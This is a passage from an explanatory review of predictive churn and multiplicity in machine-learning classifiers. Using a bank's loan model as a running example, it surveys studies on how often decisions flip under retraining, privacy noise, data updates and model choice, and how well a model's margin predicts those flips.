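Joint training worked much better. The two networks start from different weights, and the penalty on differences between their probabilities starts small because untrained networks' predictions are poor training targets. The churn figures compare networks from separate joint runs, so the compared networks never influenced each other during training. Besides the fall to 11.5% on ImageNet, churn fell from 5.7% to 4.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.3% to 8.5% on SVHN.

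Joint training achieved this without raising margins. Bhojanapalli and colleagues describe its effect on confidence as neutral in one passage and negative in another, and entropy on ImageNet rose. Calibration also improved, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 3.7 to 2.4 points. The entropy penalty widened that gap to 6.2 points because it raised the networks' confidence more than their accuracy.

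A method that lowers margins can also reduce churn. Bahri and Jiang (2021), in *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, tested label smoothing, which trains a network to give less certain answers. An ordinary label gives the right class a probability of 1 and the others 0. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.9, the right class gets 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. A network that matched these targets exactly would have a margin of only 0.10 on every picture. Yet with this setting, churn between five SVHN networks fell from 14.6% to 13.5%.

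Bahri and Jiang also developed a local version of label smoothing. They train a first network and use its raw scores to find the training examples most similar to each picture. They then mix the average label of those neighbours into the picture's own label. This reduces the influence of a wrong label when the picture's neighbours have the right one. They also tested mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and their labels.

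Both groups used the same small network design on SVHN. The first three rows below come from Bhojanapalli and colleagues, and the other four come from Bahri and Jiang.

| Training method | Accuracy | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 14.3% |
| Entropy penalty | 87.2% | 14.1% |
| Joint training | 89.6% | 8.5% |
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 14.6% |
| Label smoothing | 87.3% | 13.5% |
| Local label smoothing | 89.0% | 11.0% |
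| Mixup | 89.1% | 9.6% |

The methods that reduced churn most also raised accuracy most, and two models that make fewer errors can disagree on fewer examples. Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of the reduction, though, because label smoothing cut churn from 9.1% to 7.2% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, while lowering accuracy from 89.0% to 88.5%.

These experiments suggest that raising margins overall does little to stabilize decisions. The bank needs to know whether low-margin cases flip more often than high-margin ones within a single model. The experiments don't show this, because both papers report churn for whole test sets, or separately for right and wrong decisions, but not by margin.

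An example shows why the two questions are separate. Suppose the bank doubles every raw score in every model it trains. Applicant D's mean gap rises from 2 to 4 and the spread from 3 to 6, so the margin at the mean gap rises from 0.76 to 0.96. No decision changes, and two models still disagree about D 38% of the time. Applicants also keep the same order by margin, so the margin predicts flips as well as before. But flagging margins below 0.9 would have caught D before the doubling and would miss D after it. A margin threshold chosen for one training method therefore may not work for another.

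### Medical images

Other reseeding studies look at individual cases. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of five medical image datasets and four network designs. They started each network with weights pretrained on ImageNet and a new final layer with random weights, then trained the whole network on the medical images. Only the initial weights of the final layer differed between the 50 runs, so this is a mild form of reseeding.

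In the least stable combination, which used breast ultrasound images, the 50 networks were unanimous on only half of the images, and two networks disagreed on 10.6% on average. In the most stable, which used pictures of blood cells, the networks were unanimous on all but 1.2% of images, and two networks disagreed on 0.4% on average. For abdominal scans, eye scans and chest X-rays, the average disagreement between two networks was mostly between 3% and 7%.

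The two measures differ greatly because an image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 networks disagrees with the rest. On average, two networks disagreed on about one in five of the unstable ultrasound images, so many of those decisions would usually stay the same if the network were retrained once. The ultrasound test set also had only 156 images.

A larger network increased agreement only where it also increased accuracy. On ultrasound, a larger version of the same design raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed by 12.8 points. On chest X-rays, neither figure changed by more than 0.2 points. The X-ray networks also made many errors that persisted across seeds, which retraining with a new seed can't expose.

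Instability was concentrated on particular images, which is necessary for any score to predict it. Lockfisch and colleagues used agreement between several networks to pick out those images, but didn't test whether a single network's confidence could do so.

### Risk estimates near a treatment cutoff

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, come closer to testing the margin. They simulated patients with known true risks, so they could see how the flip rate changed with distance from the treatment cutoff, a risk of about 0.53. They trained each kind of model 100 times on the same 500 patients and tested it on 10,000 others. The table gives the average share of model pairs that disagreed about a patient.

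| True risk | Logistic regression with random updates | Network with one hidden layer | Network with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 0% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 5.9% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 6.2% | 9.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Above 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The flip rate falls quickly on both sides of the cutoff, which is consistent with the margin being a good predictor. But even in the two middle bands, at least nine out of ten pairs agreed. A bank that flagged everyone in those bands would catch most of the flips, but it would also flag many decisions that would have stayed the same.

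The logistic regression in the table varies with the random seed even though this kind of model has a single best solution. Training uses random updates, each based on a small batch of patients, and these stop at slightly different points around that solution. When Miller and Blume fitted the model with a deterministic method, changing the seed made no difference.

Training on 5,000 patients made borderline decisions more stable under reseeding for one model and less stable for the other two. For the network with one hidden layer, the flip rate fell to 5.0% for true risks of 0.4 to 0.5 and to 7.9% for 0.5 to 0.6. It rose slightly for the network with two hidden layers, to 6.9% and 11.1%, and rose to 10.1% and 13.4% for the logistic regression with random updates. In every other band, the flip rate was 0.1% or less for all three models. For the two networks, more data concentrated the flips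 in a narrower range around the cutoff, which should make them easier to flag.

This test is favourable because it uses the true risk, which a developer doesn't know. A patient with a true risk of 0.65 might get an estimate of 0.55 from one model and look borderline, or 0.75 from another and look far from the cutoff. The simulation shows that decisions are fragile for patients whose true risk is near the cutoff, but not how well one model's estimate can identify those patients.

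Miller and Blume also studied real heart attack patients, again with 100 retrainings for each setting, and sorted them by estimated risk. About 7% of the patients died within 30 days, and the treatment cutoff was also about 7%. Decisions were again least stable near the cutoff. But the networks' risk estimates varied most for high-risk patients, whose decisions rarely changed because their estimates were far above the cutoff.

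With a cutoff this low, using the margin would single out the wrong patients, as it would the wrong applicants for the lender with the 80% cutoff. A patient with an estimated risk of 7% has a margin of 0.86 but is right at the cutoff, while one with a risk of 50% has a margin of zero but is 43 points above it.

### Adding noise on purpose

Some developers add randomness to training to protect people's data. Under differential privacy, adding or removing any one person's record can change the probability of each possible trained model only slightly. The parameter ε limits this change, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy and usually more noise.

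Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, give an exact formula for how often this noise changes a decision in one simple case. A developer fits an ordinary logistic regression and then adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. If the original model has a logit margin of g for an input x, the chance that the noisy model makes the other decision is

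Φ(−g/(σ‖x‖)),

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input, the square root of the sum of its squared features. This is the earlier formula with g as the mean gap and σ‖x‖ as the spread. Here are three invented applicants, with σ set to 0.5.

| Applicant | Logit margin | Length of input | Spread | Chance of the other decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| G | 1 | 4 | 2 | 31% |
| H | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6.7% |

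F and G have the same margin, but the noise is about 13 times as likely to change G's decision. H has three times F's logit margin and is still more likely than F to get a different decision. The noise tilts the decision boundary, and a small tilt moves it further at points far from the origin (the point where all the features are zero). If every input has the same length, the noise spreads everyone's logits equally, and the margin perfectly ranks the decisions by how likely they are to change. Rescaling the inputs to equal length would therefore make the margin a much better predictor in this example.

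The formula uses the original model's margin, before noise is added. The noisy model's margin is less reliable, so the correction for seeing only one model also applies when only the noisy model is available.

Kulynych and colleagues then measured flips on real data, using a method that adds the noise during training. They trained 5,000 logistic regressions at each privacy level on four small datasets. The flip rates below are half the values they report, which are scaled so that a coin toss scores 1. On mammography records, two models disagreed on an average of 31% of cases at the strictest privacy level (ε = 0.5) and about 12% at the loosest (ε = 2.5). On credit card applications, the rates were 50% and 46%, but the models at the strictest level were barely better than guessing.

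One 56-year-old patient in the mammography data had a malignant tumour. At the strictest level, 58% of the models correctly classified it as malignant, and 42% classified it as benign. Two models would disagree about this patient 49% of the time, compared with about 27% at the loosest level.

On CIFAR-10, where training is slower, the experiment used 50 networks at each level. Each network's choice counted as ten yes-or-no answers, one for each class. On average, two networks disagreed on an answer about 5.5% of the time at the strictest level and 3% at the loosest.

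Greater accuracy wouldn't necessarily make retrained models agree more. Kulynych and colleagues used artificial data to compare models that were equally accurate but had different privacy levels, and found that those with stricter privacy could disagree more. The noise added for privacy therefore affects decisions directly as well as by lowering accuracy.

Their tests of confidence are the formula and a map of the two-feature artificial data. On the map, disagreement was generally highest near the decision boundary, but some points fairly far from it, which the original model classified confidently, also flipped often. They don't give flip rates by confidence for the real datasets.

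Measuring the flip rate of an individual case takes many retrainings. Under Kulynych and colleagues' formula, 5,000 are enough to estimate it to within four percentage points with 95% probability. With 50, the formula's error bound is so wide that it is almost useless, although they found that actual errors were smaller than the bound. The number of retrainings needed grows only slowly with the number of cases, because each new model can be tested on all of them.

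### When the data change too

Confidence can also help identify decisions that depend on the training labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) examines a classifier trained on labels written by a language model. Across six pairs of versions trained on the same clean labels with different seeds, the two versions disagreed on an average of 9.5% of decisions. When the labels contained errors, the correct decisions in the lowest quarter by confidence were the first to become wrong. However, this result concerns label errors, and disagreements between seeds trained on clean labels might not follow the same pattern.

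Reseeding doesn't measure how much a decision depends on which examples were in the training set. In Miller and Blume's simulation, the logistic regression fitted with a deterministic method never changed a decision under reseeding, but two such models trained on separate samples of 500 patients disagreed on 30% of patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5. For the network with two hidden layers, the flip rate in that band was 6% under reseeding and 40% with new samples. Reseeding caused far fewer flips here, although Miller and Blume describe the two kinds of variation as comparable for flexible models.

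If the bank chose its margin threshold only by retraining with different seeds, the threshold would probably be too low for a model trained on next year's applicants. Averaging networks trained with different seeds wouldn't reliably fix this, since Prastalo and Jablonka found that it doesn't consistently reduce churn between models trained on different samples.

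## Experiments that retrain on new or resampled data

Retraining the bank's model on a new sample of past applicants can change many more decisions than retraining it with a new seed, and the old model's margin may not predict which ones. Prastalo and Jablonka tested the margin in this setting with chemistry data, where a network predicts from a molecule's structure whether it has a property such as blocking an enzyme or damaging the liver.

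They used nine two-class datasets, after dropping others on which the network did little better than always guessing the more common class. For each dataset, they set aside a test set and trained the same small network ten times, each time with a new seed and a new bootstrap sample of the remaining 304 to 4,658 molecules.

On average, two retrained networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. On BACE, a set of possible enzyme blockers, they differed in accuracy by 1.8 points and disagreed on 16.1% of the molecules. BACE has two classes, so when two networks disagree, exactly one is right. One network was right and the other wrong on about 9% of the molecules, and the reverse was true on about 7%, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the accuracy figure.

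Datasets with more molecules didn't reliably have less churn. The largest had 15.2% churn, while one less than a third of its size had 8.0%. Within BACE, increasing the pool of training molecules from 200 to 800 lowered churn from 18.2% to 14.9%, but churn was 16.1% with all 968. With three different test sets, BACE's churn was 12.5%, 16.1% and 18.1%, so a gap of a few points between two datasets may just reflect which molecules were tested.

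Some tasks are much less stable than these. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on bootstrap samples of COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. For about half the people in the test set, two forests disagreed more than 30% of the time, and for nearly a quarter, the forests split almost evenly.

### How many flips have low margins

Prastalo and Jablonka sorted the test molecules by the entropy of a single network's prediction, which in a two-class task gives the same order as the margin. The tenth with the lowest margins contained 21% to 47% of all flips, while chance would give 10%. For comparison, they also sorted the molecules by how often retrained networks disagreed about them, and the top tenth contained 25% to 60% of flips.

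The table gives three of the nine datasets. The last two columns are calculated from the others and show how often two networks disagreed about a molecule.

| Dataset | Churn | Flips in the lowest-margin tenth | Flips in the most-disputed tenth | Disagreement in the lowest-margin tenth | Disagreement in the other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP (passing from blood to brain) | 8.5% | 46.7% | 59.4% | 40% | 5% |
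| TADF (a type of light emission) | 12.7% | 29.0% | 40.8% | 37% | 10% |
| MOF-thermal (heat resistance of porous crystals) | 21.8% | 21.1% | 24.6% | 46% | 19% |

The margin helps predict which decisions will flip when a model is retrained. On BBBP, molecules in the lowest-margin tenth were about eight times as likely to flip as the rest. But checking only that tenth would have missed more than half the flips on each of the nine datasets. On MOF-thermal, almost one in five decisions outside the lowest-margin tenth changed after retraining.

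The comparison with the disagreement ranking needs care because the ranking seems to have used all ten networks, although Prastalo and Jablonka describe it as the product of one extra retraining. On BBBP, the most-disputed tenth of molecules contains 59.4% of flips, which is possible only if two networks disagreed about those molecules 50% of the time on average. The same calculation gives 48% to 54% across the nine datasets. The highest possible rate with ten networks is 56%, so the networks must have split almost evenly on nearly all the molecules in that tenth.

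One extra network couldn't identify those molecules as precisely, because it shows only whether two networks agree. Two networks picked at random from the ten agree 44% of the time on a molecule that splits the ten evenly, and disagree 20% of the time on one that splits them nine to one.

If the ranking did use all ten networks, it was scored on the same flips that determined its order. The 25% to 60% is then the most any ranking could achieve, but this ranking can't be used as a forecast because it requires the results of the retrainings it is supposed to predict. The margin does well by comparison. The lowest-margin tenth contained between 71% and 97% as many flips as the best possible tenth. The 97% comes from the smallest dataset, where a tenth of the test set is only about eight molecules.

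A separate test uses one extra retraining and ranks molecules by how much the two networks disagree. If a chemist reviews the top 30%, this ranking finds 48% to 83% of flips, compared with 58% to 100% when the ranking uses all ten networks. (The paper's summary attributes the higher range to a single retraining, but the detailed results attribute it to all ten networks.) The two networks come from the same ten, and 17 of the 45 possible pairs include at least one of them, so it would be fairer to count flips only among the other eight. Prastalo and Jablonka don't report how many flips the margin finds at 30%, so it isn't clear whether one extra retraining beats the margin.

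Retraining can also change a case's place in a ranking, even when its margin is large enough to keep the decision the same. Chemists often test only the molecules that a network ranks as most likely to have a property. On AMES, a set of 1,164 test molecules, the ten molecules with the highest predicted probabilities differed so much between two retrained networks that they had fewer than one in common on average, although 89% of these molecules had the property. If the bank had money for only ten loans and gave them to the applicants approved with the largest margins, its choice could still depend heavily on the training sample.

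### Bagging and the shared pool

Bagging means training several models on different bootstrap samples and averaging their predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka found that bagging five networks cut churn by 40% to 54% on every dataset without reducing accuracy. Bagging two networks helped less.

Ensembles of five networks trained on the same bootstrap sample with different seeds didn't consistently reduce churn. They cut it by 4.6 points on MOF-thermal, but on the other eight datasets the change ranged from a 0.6-point fall to a 0.3-point rise. Averaging over seeds removes much of the variation that seeds cause, but all five networks still learn the peculiarities of the same sample.

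However, this comparison favours bagging because all the bootstraps come from one pool of molecules. Five bootstraps together contain more than 99% of the pool, so two bagged ensembles are trained on almost the same molecules. Two ensembles that each use a single bootstrap share only about 40% of the pool.

With enough bootstraps, any two bagged ensembles from the same pool must make the same decisions, apart from exact ties, because both approach the average over all possible bootstraps. They would agree even if the pool were unrepresentative. If the bank's records included only three self-employed applicants, all of whom defaulted, every large bagged ensemble built from those records might refuse self-employed people, while an ensemble built from another year's records might approve them. To show that bagging stabilizes decisions on new data, researchers would have to collect separate samples,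 build an ensemble from each and compare them.

Prastalo and Jablonka also propose training two networks together on different bootstraps and penalizing differences between their predictions, much as Bhojanapalli and colleagues did with a single dataset. This cut churn on BACE from 16.1% to 5.7%, and the median reduction across the nine datasets was 65%. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, but by 7.1 points on MOF-thermal.

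The penalty can also lower churn by making a model useless. When Prastalo and Jablonka applied the same penalty to ChemBERTa, a network pretrained on a large collection of molecules, its churn on BBBP fell from 4.7% to nearly zero because it put every molecule in the more common class. With a penalty one-thirtieth as strong, ChemBERTa stayed accurate and churn fell by 1.3 percentage points.

### Fresh samples of different sizes

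Simulated training samples don't have to come from a shared pool, because researchers can draw as many new ones as they like. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated patients whose risk depended on one measurement, and added ten irrelevant measurements. They drew 1,000 new samples of each size, fitted to each sample a logistic regression designed to discard irrelevant measurements, and applied every model to the same 100,000 people.

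With samples of 100, the estimates for one person with a true risk of about 50% ranged from 14% to 85%. The model that gave 85% had a margin of 0.70 for this person, who was almost exactly on the boundary. With samples of 5,000, the estimates for a person with a true risk of 50% still varied by about ten points in either direction.

Miller and Blume's experiment with fresh samples shows how far from the cutoff (about 0.53) predictions flip. The table gives the average share of model pairs that disagreed about a patient, for the logistic regression that doesn't depend on the seed and for the network with two hidden layers.

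| True risk | Logistic regression, 500 patients | Logistic regression, 5,000 patients | Network, 500 patients | Network, 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.3 | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 2.6% | 0% | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 30.4% | 10.4% | 39.8% | 15.5% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 31.3% | 11.6% | 40.4% | 17.3% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 3.1% | 0% | 12.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.1% | 0% | 2.3% | 0% |

Flips are again most common when a patient's true risk is near the cutoff, but with 500 patients the network's predictions often flip across a much wider range of true risks than they did under reseeding. For a patient with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the middle 95% of the network's estimates spanned 49 percentage points, so a single estimate could easily fall far from the cutoff.

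The chance that retraining changes a decision at a given margin therefore depends on the size of the training set. Suppose one network estimates a patient's risk at 0.65, which gives a margin of 0.30 and puts the patient 12 points above the cutoff. Miller and Blume's ranges imply a spread in the estimated risk of about 11 points with 500 training patients and 3.5 points with 5,000. Under the earlier formula for a forecast from one model, the chance that the next network makes a different decision is about 23% with 500 training patients and 0.8% with 5,000.

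*Empirical Evidence of the Hidden Costs of Overparameterization* (2025) reports that when a model has far more parameters than training examples, instability can persist as the sample grows. Simpler models, such as a small logistic regression, stabilize faster, and their instability can fall almost to zero. The paper measures instability by training repeatedly, so it doesn't test whether one model's margin would identify the unstable cases.

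Miller and Blume's figures suggest one reason for the difference, which is that more data removed most of the variation between samples but much less of the variation between seeds. For patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the range of the network's estimates shrank from 49 to 15 points when the sample grew from 500 to 5,000. The logistic regression's range shrank from 26 to 8. Both ranges shrank about as much as theory predicts for ten times as much data. But changing only the seed still gave the network a range of 14 points with 500 patients and 9 points with 5,000. Judging by the squares of these ranges, seeds account for roughly 8% of the network's variance with the small sample and more than a third with the large one.

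Margins can also mislead when developers measure them on the training cases. Riley and Collins fitted a random forest to 752 heart attack patients, 53 of whom died, then refitted it on bootstraps and compared the estimated risks of death for the same patients. With the software's default settings, patients with an original estimate of 60% or more got new estimates ranging from about 0% to 100%. The forest could grow trees of any depth, so it had probably come close to memorizing who died, and a forest refitted on a bootstrap that left out a patient would lack that patient's outcome. Limiting the depth of the trees cut the average change in a patient's estimate from 4.7 percentage points to 1.9. To measure margins fairly, the bank should use applicants left out of the training data.

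### Updating a model with more data

A bank usually keeps most of its old records when it retrains a model. Watson-Daniels and colleagues imitated this by comparing a network trained on half of a dataset with one trained on all of it. They then repeated the comparison with the first network trained on 95% of the data. They used census records (Adult), credit card defaults (Credit) and mortgage applications (HMDA).

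They also trained several networks on the original data with different seeds and recorded every case on which any two disagreed. If the predictions for these same cases also change when the data change, the bank could find the cases before new data arrive. These are the results for an ordinary network.

| Dataset | Cases that flip under reseeding | Churn, half to all | Share of these flips found by reseeding | Churn, 95% to all | Share of these flips found by reseeding |
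|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.7% | 5.8% | 58% | 2.8% | 73% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 5.0% | 47% | 2.9% | 85% |
| HMDA | 2.1% | 4.2% | 68% | 0.7% | 78% |

Reseeding predicted flips well for small updates but less well for large ones. On Credit, it flagged about one case in twenty, and those cases included 85% of the flips from the small update but fewer than half of the flips from the large one. The HMDA figures for the large update are inconsistent. If 4.2% of cases flipped and reseeding flagged 68% of those, it must have flagged at least 2.9% of all cases, but the reported figure is 2.1%. These figures may come from different sets of runs.

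Watson-Daniels and colleagues then checked whether a single network's predicted probability also indicated which cases would flip. Their measure was p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is largest at one half, so it gives the same ranking as the margin. For the ordinary network, the measure's relationship with flips varied between datasets. For a second type of network, designed to account for its own uncertainty, the measure tracked flips well on average, both under reseeding and after small updates. They present these relationships in graphs, so their strength is hard to compare with the chemistry results.

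The second network estimates how uncertain each score is and shrinks uncertain scores towards zero. With two classes, it divides the logit margin by √(1 + λσ²), where σ² is the estimated variance and λ is a setting the developer chooses. The margin then depends on the spread as well as the gap. In the earlier example, applicant D had a gap of 2 and a spread of 3, and applicant E had a gap of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2. If λ is 1 and the network estimates the spreads correctly, D's margin falls from 0.76 to 0.31 while E's stays at about 0.24. The two margins are now much closer, but D's is still slightly larger even though D's decision is much more likely to change.

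The uncertainty-aware network gave better warnings but was less stable. After the large update, it had 12% churn on HMDA, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary network, and it was worse at distinguishing the two classes. Its probabilities were also poor at identifying the cases that flipped in the ordinary network, so the bank couldn't use it to produce warnings about that network.

### Redrawing the outcomes

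The same past applicants could have had different outcomes. An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying could have defaulted, and the bank would have trained on a different label. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) study how much predictions depend on this kind of luck. They fit a model, use its probabilities to draw new labels for the same people, refit the model and repeat. They measure the variance of each person's predicted probability across the refitted models.

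For logistic regression, they prove that with enough data this variance is close to

[p(1 − p)]² × v,

where p is the person's predicted probability in the first model and v is the variance of the person's logit. The first factor is largest at one half, so the predicted probability does carry some information about instability. The second, like the effective sample size, depends on how many similar people are in the data. For a group of n identical people who have nothing in common with anyone else, the whole expression becomes p(1 − p)/n.

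A predicted probability can vary a lot with almost no risk that the decision will flip. Suppose one such group has 36 people with a predicted probability of 0.9, and another has 10,000 people with a probability of 0.5. The formula gives standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.005, so the first group's probability varies ten times as much. But that probability is eight standard deviations from one half and will almost never cross it, while the second group's decision will change in about half of all redraws. George and colleagues measure variation in probabilities, so their results don't directly give flip rates.

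The experiments used three datasets with real features and artificial labels, so the estimates could be compared with the true variance. The formula was accurate for nearly everyone. The main exceptions were 110 of about 41,000 customers in a bank's telephone marketing records, who belonged to three very small categories. The method was least reliable for customers with much more variance than the rest, about whom the bank would most need a warning. Estimates based on one set of labels were usually too low for them.

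Redrawing labels also relies on the model's own probabilities. If a model is overconfident and gives everyone a probability close to 0 or 1, the new labels will be almost the same as the old ones and its predictions will appear stable. The bank can't use this method to check whether large margins are justified, because the method assumes they are.

George and colleagues also applied the method to 13 million American home loans, using boosted decision trees to predict late payment. The standard deviation of the predicted probability was below one percentage point for 98% of loans, and the highest was about 15 points. Borrowers who had been late with a payment were more likely to have unstable predictions.

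### Rare classes

The chemistry networks were also less stable on the less common class. Prastalo and Jablonka calculated churn separately for each true class, and the difference between classes was largest on the three most unbalanced datasets.

| Dataset | Share of test molecules in the rarer class | Churn in the rarer class | Churn in the commoner class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBB-Martins (passing from blood to brain) | 22% | 18.0% | 5.2% |
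| BBBP (also passing from blood to brain) | 22% | 15.7% | 6.4% |
| CYP2D6-Sub (broken down by a liver enzyme) | 30% | 25.1% | 8.2% |

On BBB-Martins, about half of all flips were in the rarer class, which made up 22% of the molecules. For a bank, the rarer class is usually the people who will default, so if overall churn is 8%, it could be much higher among the applicants who most affect the bank's losses.

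The bank doesn't know in advance who will default, so it can't use the true class to flag decisions. The margin would help if members of the rarer class tended to be close to the boundary. Prastalo and Jablonka don't report margins by class, so their results don't show whether these flips could be predicted from the margin.

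## Comparisons of different models that are equally accurate

Retraining shows which models the bank's own training procedure tends to produce. But the bank could also replace its network with a set of decision trees, buy a model from another company, or pick a different logistic regression that fits its records almost as well. Studies of these choices compare models in a Rashomon set, which contains models that are about equally accurate. Some studies search the set for the model that disagrees most with the one in use. These searches measure how many decisions could change, which may be far more than the number that usually change.

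### Searching for disagreement

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight datasets about reoffending and failure to appear in court. For each person, they searched for the most accurate linear classifier that reverses the best model's decision about that person. They counted the case as ambiguous if this classifier's error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On COMPAS, 44% of people could have received a different decision (ambiguity), but no single replacement within the one-point limit would have changed more than 17% of decisions (discrepancy).

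The gap between ambiguity and discrepancy can be much wider. Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants and 1,000 competing models. Each model changes the decision about one applicant, and no two models change the decision about the same applicant. Ambiguity is then 100%, discrepancy is 0.1%, and any two of the competing models disagree about 0.2% of applicants. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) uses a similar case to show that ambiguity can be 100% even when the tolerance allows only one extra error.

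Ambiguity also grows with the number of models. If one model in 50 would refuse an applicant, a random set of 10 models has an 18% chance of including one that refuses, and a set of 100 has an 87% chance. Two randomly chosen models would still disagree about the applicant only 4% of the time.

The margin and the number of similar people in the data both affect which decisions such a search can reverse. Suppose the bank has 10,000 past applicants, sorted into groups, and its model can decide each group separately. In one group, 36 of 40 applicants repaid. A model that refuses the whole group instead of approving it makes 36 errors rather than 4, an increase of 32. In another group, 2,200 of 4,000 repaid, so refusing everyone adds 400 errors. A tolerance of one percentage point allows 100 extra errors, so the small group is ambiguous and the large one isn't, even though the small group's margin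 is 0.80 and the large group's is 0.10. The number of extra errors is the margin times the size of the group.

Retraining on new samples would almost never reverse either decision, because both repayment rates are more than six standard errors above one half. A model that refuses the small group is within the tolerance, but ordinary training would hardly ever produce it. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when the bank's next model is unlikely to change many decisions.

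### Conflicting probabilities

Two models can give a person different risks and still lead to the same decision. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels and colleagues find the lowest and highest probabilities that any competing model gives each person. They then redefine ambiguity and discrepancy to count predicted probabilities that change by at least a chosen amount.

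For changes of at least 20 percentage points, among competing models whose loss (the error measure that training minimizes) was within 1% of the best, ambiguity was 35% on mammography records, 51% on rearrest records and 96% on sleep apnoea records. Discrepancy was only 3.6%, 5.4% and 1.2%, respectively. Nearly every apnoea patient's risk estimate could shift by at least 20 points under some competing model, but no single model would shift more than 1.2% of the estimates that far.

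Competing models were most likely to conflict on cases with predicted probabilities near 50%. On the mammography data, every case with an estimated risk between 45% and 55% was ambiguous when the competing models had nearly the best AUROC. This is partly an effect of the probability scale, because raising or lowering a logit by 1 moves a probability of 50% by 23 percentage points but one of 95% by at most 8. The result therefore doesn't show that raw scores vary more near the decision boundary.

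The number of similar records mattered here too. Fewer than 10% of cases with more than 20 exact duplicates were ambiguous. On artificial data, unusual cases near the boundary were ambiguous more often than unusual cases far from it.

Hsu and Calmon sum up the variation for each case in a single number, which they call Rashomon capacity. It compares the models' probabilities with a central set of probabilities and weights the models to make the average difference as large as possible. The capacity is 1 if all the models give the same probabilities, and it equals the number of classes if, for every class, some model is certain of it. With two classes, models that put the first class at 0.49 and 0.51 give a capacity barely above 1, while models at 0.85 and 0.10 give about 1.4. The models in each pair make different decisions, so a count of flips can't separate the near-tie from the serious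 conflict, as Rashomon capacity does.

### Confidence on nine credit datasets

Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, examined how disagreement between different kinds of models relates to their confidence. Cavus used nine credit-risk datasets with between 1,000 and 251,503 records each. An automated tool trained up to 20 models on each dataset, from four families: boosted decision trees, random forests, neural networks and penalized logistic regressions.

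The Rashomon set contained every model whose AUROC was within 5% of the best. AUROC measures how well a model ranks people in one outcome class above those in the other. For each person in the test set, Cavus calculated the average confidence of all models in the set and the share of competing models that disagreed with the best model.

On all nine datasets, disagreement fell as average confidence rose, and the models mostly agreed above a confidence of 0.90. On two datasets, disagreement peaked near the decision boundary, where models could disagree on 50% to 80% of cases. Cavus calls the relationship between confidence and disagreement a strong inverse correlation but shows it in graphs without giving coefficients, so we can't say how much its strength varied between datasets.

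Models can disagree even when their average confidence is high. If half the models gave an applicant a 0.95 chance of repaying and the other half gave 0.05, average confidence would be 0.95 and the models would split evenly. Cavus's results suggest that such splits are uncommon in credit data, even between models as different as forests and logistic regressions.

These results don't show how well one model's margin would predict disagreement among the models. The bank would have to train all the models to calculate their average confidence. Averaging also evens out much of the random variation in a single model's score, so one model's confidence would probably be a weaker predictor.

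As in the chemistry datasets, the models disagreed more about the rarer class. Here they were also less confident about that class, so a confidence threshold should catch some of the extra disagreement.

### How recalibration changes agreement

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match the frequencies observed in data kept out of training. Cavus set aside 20% of each dataset for this and recalibrated each model separately, using three methods. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve from old probabilities to new ones. Beta calibration fits a slightly more flexible curve. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, with each step set to the observed frequency among the cases it covers.

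Recalibrating badly calibrated models can remove disagreements that come only from their different scales. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if a developer halved all of a model's probabilities, its AUROC would stay the same and both versions would belong to Cavus's Rashomon set. But an applicant whose predicted chance of repaying was 0.8 would drop to 0.4 and be refused. After recalibration, both versions would give the applicant about the same probability.

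When models are already well calibrated, recalibration has little scale error to remove and may add noise. The table shows both effects for an invented applicant. The bank approves anyone whose probability of repayment is above 0.5. It replaces each model's probability with the repayment rate among held-out applicants to whom that model gave similar scores, as one step of an isotonic regression would.

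| | Original probability | Similar held-out applicants who repaid | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly calibrated model 1 | 0.60 | 580 of 1,000 | 0.58 |
| Badly calibrated model 2 | 0.35 | 570 of 1,000 | 0.57 |
| Well-calibrated model 3 | 0.52 | 11 of 20 | 0.55 |
| Well-calibrated model 4 | 0.53 | 9 of 20 | 0.45 |

Models 1 and 2 disagreed before recalibration and agree afterwards. Models 3 and 4 agreed before, but model 4 now refuses the applicant. The two models sort applicants differently, so each new probability is estimated from a different group of 20 people. If the true repayment rate in model 4's group is 53%, there is a 31% chance that fewer than half of the 20 will repay. With 2,000 people, the chance would be 0.3%.

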